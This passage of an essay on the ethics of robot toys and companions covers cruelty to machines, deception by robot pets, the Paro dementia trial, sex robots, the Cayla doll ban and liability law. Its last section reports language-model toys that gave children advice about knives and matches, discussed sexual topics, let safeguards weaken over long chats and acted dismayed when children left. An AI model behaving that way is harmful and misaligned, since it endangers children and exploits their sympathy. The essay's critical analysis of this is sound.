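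Flattery replies that moral reactions don't depend much on such beliefs. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking its robot dog Spot, which scrambles to stay on its feet. Many viewers were upset, although hardly anyone thought that Spot could suffer. Darling's workshop participants also agreed that their dinosaurs felt nothing. When she asked whether the law should protect such robots from abuse, most called the idea ridiculous.

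Cruelty to a machine can upset people even when the machine doesn't act as if it were in pain. Darling recalls a brief trend of internet videos in which people set fire to Tickle Me Elmo, a talking doll that kept giggling as it burned. Daniel Roth, who wrote about the videos for Wired, said they made him feel sick even though he didn't like Elmo.

These examples show that people can have the reaction even when they believe nothing is suffering. Sweeney's objection can still succeed, because beliefs might affect what people learn from overriding the reaction. A first-aid student may wince the first time she presses hard on a dummy's chest. By the end of the course she presses without wincing, and nobody expects her to have become rougher with her friends. She knows what she is doing and why, and that knowledge may keep the habit from affecting how she treats people.

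Simon Coghlan, in *Can you be cruel to a robot pet?*, allows that realistic machines might "fool" people below the level of conscious belief. If so, the danger should grow as the machines become more lifelike, and it should be small for a toy dog that, in its calm state, wags its tail when kicked.

### Whether overriding the reaction weakens it

Most experiments on how people treat robots have recorded people's reactions on a single occasion. To find out whether those reactions fade, researchers would have to measure them, let people mistreat a machine many times, and measure them again.

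Suppose that after a hundred kicks, the toy's whimper no longer bothered the brother. He might have learned that this toy's whimper means nothing, which is true, or he might have come to mind whimpers less in general. Only the second would be worrying. His reaction to the toy alone can't show which has happened, so someone would have to watch what he does when a real puppy whimpers.

Some people expect the opposite, that hitting a machine is a harmless way to work off anger. Darling once told Charlie Brooker, who created the television series *Black Mirror*, that nobody knew whether violence towards lifelike robots was a healthy outlet. Brooker finished her sentence by suggesting that it might just train "people's cruelty muscles". Both ideas sound plausible, so sounding plausible is not a good enough reason to accept either.

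### Whether it carries over to people

Flattery wrote in 2023 that he knew of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat other people. Defenders of the argument therefore rely mainly on evidence about video games and animals.

The American Psychological Association reviewed research on violent video games in 2020 and reported that playing them is associated with more aggressive behaviour and less empathy. Other researchers have found no such link, and nobody has established that the games cause serious violence. Flattery points out that a decisive experiment would be unethical, since no review board would let researchers wait to see whether their volunteers assaulted someone. He also thinks a robot may affect people more than a character on a screen, because it has a body and shares a room with its user.

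He considers animals a better comparison, because people who are violent to animals are more likely to be violent to people. In many American states, a report of cruelty to animals can lead to an investigation of possible child abuse. But Darling notes that cruelty to animals may be a sign of violence towards people rather than a cause, and that the research on whether it makes children more violent is mixed.

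Cruelty to toys and cruelty to people can be strongly linked even if one doesn't lead to the other. Suppose that, of 1,000 children with toy dogs, 100 have little concern for others. Of these 100, 80 regularly kick their toys and half hit their classmates. Of the other 900, 90 kick their toys and a tenth hit their classmates. Suppose also that, within each group, children who kick toys are as likely to hit classmates as children who don't. Overall, about 29% of the children who kick toys would still hit classmates, compared with 11% of those who don't.

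| | Children | Number who hit classmates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick their toys | 170 | 40 + 9 = 49 | 29% |
| Don't kick their toys | 830 | 10 + 81 = 91 | 11% |

Children who kick their toys are more than two and a half times as likely to hit a classmate as children who don't. Taking away every toy dog would not prevent any of the hitting, but a teacher could still use toy-kicking as a warning sign.

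Flattery accepts that an underlying lack of empathy may explain some of the correlation between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people. He doubts that it explains all of it and thinks that continued cruelty could worsen that trait. This is possible, but it assumes something close to the argument's conclusion.

Researchers could test the idea by measuring milder outcomes than assault. They might give some children a toy dog that whimpers when hit and give other children one that clicks, encourage both groups to hit their toys during a game, and see how quickly each child comforts a crying classmate. Even this would raise ethical problems, since the researchers would be testing whether they could make children less kind. A short experiment could also miss an effect that takes years to appear.

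Bryson fears a different harm, that affection for robots will use up time and money that people need from one another. Darling doubts that empathy runs out like this, since parents don't love their first child less when they have a second. She cites a 2019 study by Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino, in which Americans who favoured government help with health care were over 80% more likely to support animal rights than those who opposed it. This is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that caring about one group makes anyone care more about another, and it has no bearing on Bryson's point about money.

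### The reply that animals suffer and robots don't

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) argue in *Why robots should not be treated like animals* that comparisons with animals are misleading in this debate because animals suffer and robots do not, so the main reason for protecting animals doesn't apply to robots.

In his blog post *Are robots like animals?* (2019), Danaher replies that they assert this difference but do little to support it. He relies on ethical behaviourism, and the toy dog fails its test.

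The difference also matters less to the indirect argument than it seems to. Kant thought that animals could suffer, but he told people to be kind to them because of the effect of cruelty on the person who is cruel. Flattery therefore replies that, for the argument to apply, a robot only has to set off the same reactions in people as a suffering animal does.

Johnson and Verdicchio raise two further objections directly against the indirect argument. First, they doubt that violence to animals carries over to people, because farmers and slaughterhouse workers harm animals as part of their job without going on to harm people. This shows that violence to animals doesn't always lead to violence to people, though it could still raise the risk for some people. It also suggests that the purpose of the act may matter, since a slaughterhouse worker kills animals to earn a living, while the brother kicks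 his dog because he enjoys it.

They also object that, even if cruelty to robots did make people crueller, the best response might be to change the robots. Unlike animals, which can't be redesigned to stop them suffering, robots can be redesigned so that they don't appear to suffer. For the toy dog, this would mean deleting the whimper from one entry in the table.

Flattery reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite position. He argues that someone who accepts the indirect argument has a reason to protect sentient-like robots, but a prior reason not to make them, because the robots create the risk. He allows that good uses, such as health care, may outweigh this prior reason.

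Danaher agrees that design could help but thinks this would be difficult, because people identify with almost anything that seems to act for itself. The Hexbug experiment supports him, since its largest effect came from a few sentences about a silent, motionless toy. So an owner might still be unable to bear seeing a toy dog kicked even if it didn't whimper.

Danaher also agrees with Johnson and Verdicchio that the indirect argument does not need the analogy with animals. Finding out whether cruelty to robots makes people crueller requires evidence about robots. He expects good evidence to be hard to get, because violence has many causes and any one of them is likely to have a small effect.

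### From a reason to a rule

*Flattery* discusses the indirect argument as a possible basis for laws. Existing laws forbid the brother to smash his sister's robot dog because it is her property. A law based on this argument would also forbid him to smash his own, much as laws against cruelty to animals apply to owners.

A law against cruelty to simple machines would be hard to justify on the present evidence. People do many things that make them more likely to treat others badly. Flattery's examples include having several drinks and working in a very stressful job. Societies allow most of these things, even where the evidence of harm is much stronger than for toy dogs. He thinks this counts against banning everything that carries a risk, but leaves room for protecting the most lifelike robots. The toy dog would be among the last to qualify for that protection.

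A parent needs much less evidence than a legislature does to act on the worry that cruelty to a simple machine harms people. If a parent asks a boy to stop kicking his toy and the worry turns out to be groundless, the boy has lost very little. The parent could also find out why he enjoys kicking it.

### Cruelty as a fault of character

Suppose the brother, now old, is spending the last evening of his life alone. He claps, the dog barks, and he kicks it once more to hear the whimper. He will never meet anyone again, so the kick can't make him treat anyone worse. Someone who still finds the kick ugly must be objecting to the sort of person he is.

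Philosophers have written less about this objection as it applies to machines. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 works on whether artificial beings deserve moral concern and classed only five as relying mainly on virtue ethics, which starts from good and bad character.

In its weaker form, the objection is that the kick is a sign of bad character. The Hexbug experiment gives this some support, since people with less empathic concern hit the toy sooner. But a person might also hit it quickly because she trusts the experimenter, dislikes insects or recognizes that the toy is a piece of plastic. The old man's kick is a better sign, because nobody asked him to do it. Even so, an act that reveals a fault need not be a fault itself. If the kick only reveals his cruelty, he would be just as cruel if the machine's batteries had been flat that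 evening.

In the stronger form, enjoying the appearance of suffering is itself a fault, whatever it leads to. This is more plausible in some cases than in others. An engineer who kicks the toy dog to test its switch has done nothing cruel. A man who kicks it because he wrongly believes it feels pain is trying to be cruel, and fails only because the toy feels nothing. Few people would think better of him once they learned this.

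The old man is a harder case because he knows that the toy feels nothing. Critics can compare him to someone who enjoys a violent film or plays the villain on stage. Defenders can answer that it depends on what he enjoys. If he just likes making the toy do something, as a child likes a whoopee cushion, he would be equally pleased if it played a tune. But if he enjoys only the whimper, because it makes him think of a dog in pain, then he takes pleasure in the thought of suffering. That seems worse than enjoying a tune, even if he would never hurt a real dog.

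The kick alone doesn't show which of these he is doing, so the virtue argument can't condemn every kick. Similarly, someone who can't bring herself to hit a Hexbug called Frank may be kind, but her reluctance alone doesn't show good character, which also includes judging where kindness is needed. Someone who rescued Frank but ignored an experimenter with a broken finger would be judging badly.

The virtue argument doesn't make the toy dog a moral patient, because cruelty doesn't need a victim. The man who wrongly believes that the dog feels pain is at fault for what he wants, and he would have the same fault if he kicked a rolled-up blanket in the dark, believing it to be a dog.

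The artefact view is therefore compatible with both arguments. Flattery even begins by assuming that robots have no moral status. Coeckelbergh, Gunkel and others have complained that rights based on this argument would protect robots only for people's sake. A defender of the artefact view can agree and see nothing wrong with that.

Both arguments give further reason to treat kicking a toy dog differently from kicking a kettle. A boy may enjoy the toy's whimper because it makes him think of suffering, and if cruelty to toys carries over to people, his treatment of the toy could also lead to harm to others, such as classmates he hits.

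## What designers, sellers and users owe to people

Even if nobody can wrong the toy dog, people can use it to wrong one another. A company could sell it to a lonely widower as a friend, or connect its microphone to the internet without telling him. On the artefact view, the real ethical questions about such machines concern wrongs like these, and several are harder than the question of whether the dog itself matters.

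### Whether robot pets deceive their owners

Sparrow (2002) objected in *The March of the Robot Dogs* that robot pets benefit people mainly by deceiving them. Sony's AIBO was fairly new at the time, and some engineers hoped that robot animals would keep lonely old people company. Sony advertised AIBO as "not a toy" and claimed it had "real emotions and instincts".

1. Much of the good that a pet does its owner comes from their relationship, in which another creature shares experiences and returns affection.
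2. A robot pet has no experiences and no affection, so an owner can seem to get this good only by being mistaken about the robot, consciously or not.
3. People have a weak duty to themselves to see the world as it is.
4. So an owner who indulges the mistake fails in that duty, and a maker who intends or can foresee the mistake acts unethically.

Sparrow criticises makers more harshly than owners, whose failing he thinks may be foolish rather than unethical. He also accepts that some benefits don't depend on the owner being mistaken about the robot. For example, a robot dog gives its owner something to talk about with the neighbours, and it can entertain him as a television or a spinning top does.

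Sparrow argues that illusory experiences count for nothing in a human life, so the widower gains nothing from enjoying his robot dog's company if the enjoyment rests on an illusion. Sparrow's example is a version of the "experience machine", in which a family connects its bedridden grandparents to a device that makes them believe they are going to dances and skiing downhill. They are delighted, yet few people would think this an acceptable response to their loneliness. Sparrow's conclusion still seems too strong, since a pleasant dream is surely a little better for the dreamer than a nightmare. The grandparents have also lost touch with nearly everything around them, whereas a man who spends an hour with a robot dog still has the rest of his day for other things.

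The second step is the most disputed. Sparrow accepts that most owners know their pet is a robot, but he infers that those who love it as they would love an animal must subconsciously hold a false belief. Critics reply that people can respond warmly to something without believing that it feels anything. A child who says her doll is upset and cuddles it is pretending. Pretending takes less imagination with a robot that cries out than with a blank-faced doll, but the same is true of a puppet, and adults can feel sorry for a puppet without believing that it has feelings.

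One way to tell pretence from belief is to see whether someone acts on the belief when doing so is inconvenient. A man who says his toy dog will miss him is probably pretending if he then leaves it in a drawer for a fortnight, but he may believe it if he cancels his holiday so that the dog won't be lonely.

The reply therefore answers Sparrow's charge for many owners, but not for those who can't reliably tell pretence from reality, such as very young children and some people with dementia. It also doesn't excuse every maker, because a company can create a false belief that it didn't intend but could have foreseen.

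Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, worries that widespread use of robot pets could make people lose valuable ways of living that help define who they are. He denies that the problem with robot pets is sentimentality. His worry would remain even if no owner had illusions about their robot. If everyone in a town replaced their dog with a robot, people there might forget how to look after an animal.

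### The British principles of robotics

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together specialists in technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences, who drafted five rules for robotics. Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published the rules in *Principles of Robotics* (2016). The drafters started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws but rejected them, mainly because Asimov addressed them to robots, and instead wrote rules for the people who design, sell and use robots.

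The drafters wrote two versions of the fourth rule, which covers deception. The semi-legal version calls robots "manufactured artefacts" and forbids designing them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users. It adds that "their machine nature should be transparent". The version for the general public forbids only the use of the illusion of emotions and intent to exploit vulnerable users.

The two versions can give different results. The toy dog's whimper creates an illusion of emotion, but if nobody exploits it, the dog satisfies the public version. To satisfy the other, the company would also have to let people find out how the dog works. Boden and colleagues don't object to the illusion itself, and they welcome toys that comfort people who can't keep a pet. But they want anyone who deals with a robot to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, perhaps using a bar code or a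 public register. The toy dog's maker could do this by printing all nine entries on the box.

The ban on exploitation is aimed at commercial abuse. Once an owner is attached to a robot, its manufacturer could claim that it has needs that cost money. For example, a new model of the toy dog might whimper every evening until someone buys it a "vitamin" code from the company's website. A father might know exactly how the toy works and still pay because his daughter is in tears. Transparency wouldn't help him much, so the ban on exploitation is needed as well.

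In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott asks what counts as deceptive design. Sparrow and a co-author argued in a 2006 paper that any use of a robot as a companion is deceptive, because robots can never be genuine social actors. Prescott points out that if they are right, the fourth rule could be used to condemn every robot companion. The drafters clearly didn't intend that, and they can resist it by pointing to the word "exploit". But the rule does least for the people it is most meant to protect. Someone with severe dementia can't use a bar code, so her family and carers take on the duty to understand the machine and judge whether it is doing any good.

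Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the academics at the meeting were strikingly unanimous that the greatest moral hazard lay in the charisma of robots and in people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines. That hazard grows as people become more attached to a machine, whether or not anyone has lied to them.

### What switching on the seal adds

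A carer deciding whether to use a robot pet needs to know what it does for people. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested Paro with 415 people who had dementia and lived in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. They assigned each home at random to one of three groups:

- in nine homes, 138 residents received Paro;
- in ten homes, 140 residents received the same seal with its robotic features disabled;
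- in nine homes, 137 residents received only their usual care.

Sessions with a seal lasted fifteen minutes and took place three afternoons a week for ten weeks. An assistant handed over the seal with the same short introduction each time and then left, so that the results would reflect the effect of the seal rather than the assistant. Paro might do better than usual care because people like holding something soft, so only the comparison between the two seals shows what the electronics added.

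The researchers filmed the residents and measured how long they showed various moods and kinds of interest. The table gives the differences in the video-based scores after ten weeks, in points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Paro compared with switched-off seal | Paro compared with usual care | Switched-off seal compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 13.06 more* | Not applicable | Not applicable |
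| Talking to the seal | 3.61 more* | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | 0.79 more | 1.12 more* | 0.32 more |
| Neutral mood | 0.50 more | 3.09 less* | 3.58 less* |
| Reduction in agitation | 1.28 more | 3.33 more* | 2.05 more |

The clearest effect of the electronics was that residents looked at the seal more, a difference of medium size. They also talked to it a little more. For pleasure, Paro did significantly better than usual care and the switched-off seal didn't, but the difference between the two seals was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 1.74). The electronics may have added a modest amount of pleasure or none.

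The results for agitation are weaker still. On the videos, residents given Paro were only slightly less agitated than those given usual care. When care staff rated the residents on a standard questionnaire, the three groups didn't differ, but many staff left the questionnaire incomplete, which could have hidden a difference.

Some of Paro's early appeal wore off. In the first week, residents' pleasure score rose by an average of 6.15 points during a session with Paro and 0.65 with the switched-off seal. By the tenth week, the figures were 2.71 and 1.52, and the gap was no longer significant. The moving seal evidently still caught people's attention, as the gap in looking fell only from about 14 points in the first week to 12 in the tenth.

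The two seals differed in more than responsiveness, since the switched-off one didn't move at all. To find out whether residents cared that Paro responded to *them*, researchers would need to compare it with a seal that moved and cried at random, which residents might look at just as much.

*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology for people with dementia, describes an analysis of a ten-week Paro programme in which people with milder impairment and less agitation gained more. If Paro worked by passing for a real animal, one might expect the most impaired people to gain most, since they are the easiest to mislead. But this is only weak evidence against Sparrow's argument, because severe dementia makes it harder to engage with anything.

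Sparrow also fears that robots will replace human company. The trial can't show what residents would lose if a home chose the seal over such company, because no group received fifteen minutes with a friendly person. Moyle and colleagues advise against using Paro to replace staff time. They suggest using it when staff are busy anyway, and say that an ordinary soft toy may serve where money is short.

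A carer also owes the resident some say in whether to spend time with Paro. The researchers asked for each person's spoken agreement at every session, even when a relative had already signed the consent form. They had good reason to, because anger rose slightly among residents with Paro in the first and fifth weeks. The videos showed that residents were sometimes angry at being interrupted by Paro and sometimes at having it taken away, rather than at the seal itself.

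### Sex robots and consent

*Is Sex With Robots Rape?* (Eskens, 2017) tries to explain why sex with a robot can be permissible even though the robot can't consent, without weakening the rule against sex with a person who can't consent. That rule forbids sex with someone who is unconscious, and it might seem to forbid sex with robots too.

Programming a robot to say yes does not make it able to consent. Words count as consent only if the speaker understands what she is agreeing to and chooses it freely. A doll that plays a recorded "yes" or "no" when someone presses a sensor is neither consenting nor refusing.

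Eskens rejects three other explanations. The first is that robots are artificial, but then a person's consent would matter less with each artificial body part she acquired. The second is that sex can't harm a robot, but having sex with an unconscious person is a serious wrong even if the victim suffers no harm and never finds out. The third is that robots fall much further short of the mental capacities needed for consent than any human or animal does. Eskens replies that valid consent is either present or absent, so coming closer to it makes no difference.

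Her own explanation is that people need consent only from beings with moral status. Sex robots have no sentience, self-awareness or moral understanding, so she concludes that they have no moral status and that people don't need their consent.

Some philosophers give an oak a little moral status, yet nobody thinks a gardener needs its consent to prune it, so moral status alone can't make consent necessary. It also seems to matter whether the being has, or could have, a point of view from which the act might be unwelcome. A doll with recorded phrases has neither moral status nor a point of view, so its consent isn't needed. That doesn't mean using the doll is always innocent, and Eskens leaves other objections open.

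### What a sex robot symbolises

Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, finds the same pattern in most of those other objections.

1. Sex robots represent ethically troubling ideas about sex.
2. If they do, making or using them will have bad consequences.
3. So making or using them will have bad consequences, and people should probably do something about it.

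Sinziana Gutiu expects most sex robots to look like a stereotyped ideal woman and to be always available. She argues that this would teach users to disregard consent and would reinforce attitudes that harm women. Kathleen Richardson, who campaigns against sex robots, thinks their designers model them on the relation between a sex worker and a client, in which only the client's wishes count. In both arguments, the people who could complain are women whom the robots misrepresent or whom users later mistreat, and perhaps the users themselves, and neither argument depends on the robot being a victim.

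Danaher thinks the first premise is plausible for many sex robots, but he doesn't treat the symbolism as fixed. Designers could change the robot, and a society could change what the robot means. In a story he borrows from Herodotus, the Greeks honoured their dead by burning them and the Callatians by eating them, and each found the other's custom appalling. Sometimes a society should change such meanings. The Fore of Papua New Guinea showed respect by eating dead relatives' brains, which spread a fatal disease, so they had a strong reason to show it another way.

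If symbols can change, much depends on their consequences, which are hard to predict. Regular use of a compliant robot might make a man impatient with real partners, or it might give him an outlet that harms no one. Danaher therefore suggests treating the development of sex robots as a social experiment, under ethical standards like those for medical research. His point about symbols also goes beyond the Kantian worry that cruelty to machines leads to cruelty to people, because the open sale of such robots might make women feel less respected even if no user behaved worse.

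Danaher suggests that a robot could sometimes refuse at random, and give a clear sign of willingness when it doesn't. The designer would then have to decide what the robot does if the user ignores a refusal. If it responds as usual, it represents a refusal that doesn't matter, which is arguably worse than no refusal at all. Switching itself off would be better symbolically. In a machine with fixed rules, somebody has to program this response, and can fairly be asked to defend it.

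### The doll that Germany banned

My Friend Cayla looked like an ordinary doll. When a child asked it a question, it sent the sound over Bluetooth to a phone app, which searched for an answer online. The Bluetooth connection had no password, so anyone nearby with a phone could connect to the doll, listen through its microphone and talk to the child through its loudspeaker.

In February 2017 Germany's Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, took the doll off the market. German law prohibited transmitters that were disguised as everyday objects and could secretly pick up conversations. The ban covered owning such a device as well as selling one, so the agency told parents to make their dolls unusable, though it said it didn't plan to take action against them.

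The company also had a duty to people who weren't its customers. A friend who came round to play could have her private conversation exposed, even though her parents hadn't bought the doll or agreed to anything. Seven years earlier, the British drafters had written one rule that robots should comply with privacy law and another that they should be secure, including against hackers.

Cayla also had faults unrelated to its connection. The Norwegian Consumer Council, which examined the doll in 2016, objected that it came with pre-written lines praising Disney films. A child would hear these as a friend's opinion, so a company can exploit a child's trust even through a toy that sends no data to anyone.

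The toy dog is much safer in this respect, because its microphone circuit reduces all speech to a pulse and the dog can't transmit it. But buyers can't see that from outside. In early 1999, news organisations reported that the US National Security Agency had banned Furbies, which couldn't record speech, from its offices for fear that they would repeat secrets. If even an intelligence agency was unsure what a toy did with sound, parents have good reason to want to be told.

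### Who pays for an injury

The grandfather who fell when the toy dog barked may want compensation more than an explanation. The European Union adopted a new product liability directive in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Toys already on sale before then stay under the 1985 rules.

Under both sets of rules, he has to prove that the dog was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. He doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. This avoids much of the problem of many hands, because he can win without learning who was at fault.

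The new directive makes such claims easier. It treats software as a product, so a fault in the dog's table can count as a defect, just as a loose wire can. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or authorised representative there, the injured person can claim against a company that stores and ships the toy within the EU. Damage now expressly includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. The four-year-old's fright wouldn't qualify if it passed the same day, but a lasting anxiety disorder might.

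Other rules aim to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. The EU already limits how loud toys may be, to protect children's hearing. A new toy safety regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, though most of its requirements will apply only from 1 August 2030. It directs manufacturers to consider, where relevant, the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health. The barking loop would be worth assessing for such risks even if every bark were within the noise limit.

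The regulation also introduces a digital product passport, which a buyer or inspector can open by scanning a code on the toy. This resembles the bar code that Boden and colleagues imagined, but its main purpose is to show that the toy complies with safety law, so a parent could read a complete passport and still not learn why the dog whimpers.

### Toys whose makers don't write the answers

Some newer toys look like Cayla or the toy dog but answer through a language model. The toy sends the child's words to a remote computer, the model generates a reply, and the toy speaks it aloud. The company writes instructions for the model and may add filters, but nobody there writes or reads the reply before the child hears it.

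In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several such toys in its *Trouble in Toyland* report. The worst results came from Kumma, a FoloToy teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model. It told testers where to find knives and matches, and discussed sexual practices in detail. Safeguards tended to weaken as conversations went on. Some of the toys expressed dismay when a tester said it was time to leave. After the report appeared, OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access, and FoloToy temporarily withdrew the bear from sale.

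When a toy acts dismayed that a child is leaving, the objection is an old one, that the company is using the child's sympathy to keep her playing. The same objection would apply if a designer made the toy dog whimper whenever a child put it down. Kumma's advice about matches is a different problem, because the teddy bear could give it without anyone deciding that it should.

This changes what a careful company has to do before selling the toy. The toy dog's designer can check all nine entries in an afternoon, but nobody can check every reply that a language model might give, so the company has to test a sample. Suppose testers hold 300 conversations and find nothing harmful. If 1% of conversations were harmful, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. But it does little to rule out a rate of half a percent.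 At that rate, ten thousand children each having one conversation a day would have about fifty harmful conversations daily. This reasoning also assumes that the testers talk to the toy as children do and for as long, which isn't true of short tests.

The table compares the main duties for the two kinds of toy.

| Duty | Toy dog with nine rules | Toy that uses a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Being open about the machine | Publish the table | Explain that a model composes the replies, who runs it and what happens to the child's words |
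| Testing before sale | Check every entry | Test many conversations, including long ones, and limit what the toy can discuss |
| Care after sale | Act on complaints and fix new dogs | Also watch for new failures and test again whenever the model changes |
| Privacy | Add no way to record or transmit speech | Collect little, protect it and delete it |
| Paying for injuries | The manufacturer pays if a defect caused the injury | The same, and the model's supplier may be liable too |

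The duties of honesty and compensation hardly change. A company can't excuse itself by saying that the model chose the words, any more than it could by blaming the toy dog. According to the preamble to the new product liability directive, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias's worry that nobody has enough control over a learning machine therefore matters less for compensation than for blame.

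Some recent laws apply to one kind of toy and not the other. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it covers a talking bear with a language model but not the toy dog. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban is close to the fourth British principle, but carries penalties. In California, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026 requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. Whether the law covers a toy depends partly on whether the toy can sustain a relationship across conversations. In the same month, a Californian senator proposed a four-year halt to the sale of toys with companion chatbots.

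A reminder every three hours is of limited use to a four-year-old, who may repeat that the bear is a computer and still think it is cross with her. The reply to Sparrow based on pretence is also weaker for the bear than for the toy dog. A child playing with the toy dog has to make up most of the story herself, but the bear can generate its own, store her name and contradict her if she says it isn't real.

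Owners of a robot that needs an online service also depend on its maker staying in business, whereas a toy dog still barks after its maker goes bankrupt. In December 2024 the maker of Moxie, a $799 robot companion for children that relied on an online language model, announced that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working. Parents had to explain this to children who thought of Moxie as a friend. A company that encourages a child to befriend a machine it can't promise to keep running owes the parents a warning before they buy it, and ideally a version that works without the company.

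The duty to protect privacy grows most, because a toy with a language model has to process the child's actual words, and companies often keep them. In January 2026 security researchers found that Bondu, which makes a talking toy for children, had left about 50,000 chat transcripts open to anyone who logged in to its website with a Google account. The company fixed the problem quickly after the researchers reported it. In the United States, amended rules on children's online privacy forbid companies from keeping children's personal information indefinitely. Most companies had to comply by April 2026.

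Deleting the transcripts leaves a problem, because a child may tell a toy something that an adult ought to know. If a girl tells her bear that someone at home is hurting her, and the company's system processes her words well enough to reply, the company can hardly claim it had no chance to notice. Yet a toy that reports conversations to her parents might report this one to the person who is hurting her, and a company whose staff listened to every child would be doing much of what Germany banned Cayla for making possible. Designers have to decide in advance what should happen, preferably with advice from people who work in child protection. The toy dog's designer never faced that decision, because the dog barks at any loud enough speech, whatever the words.
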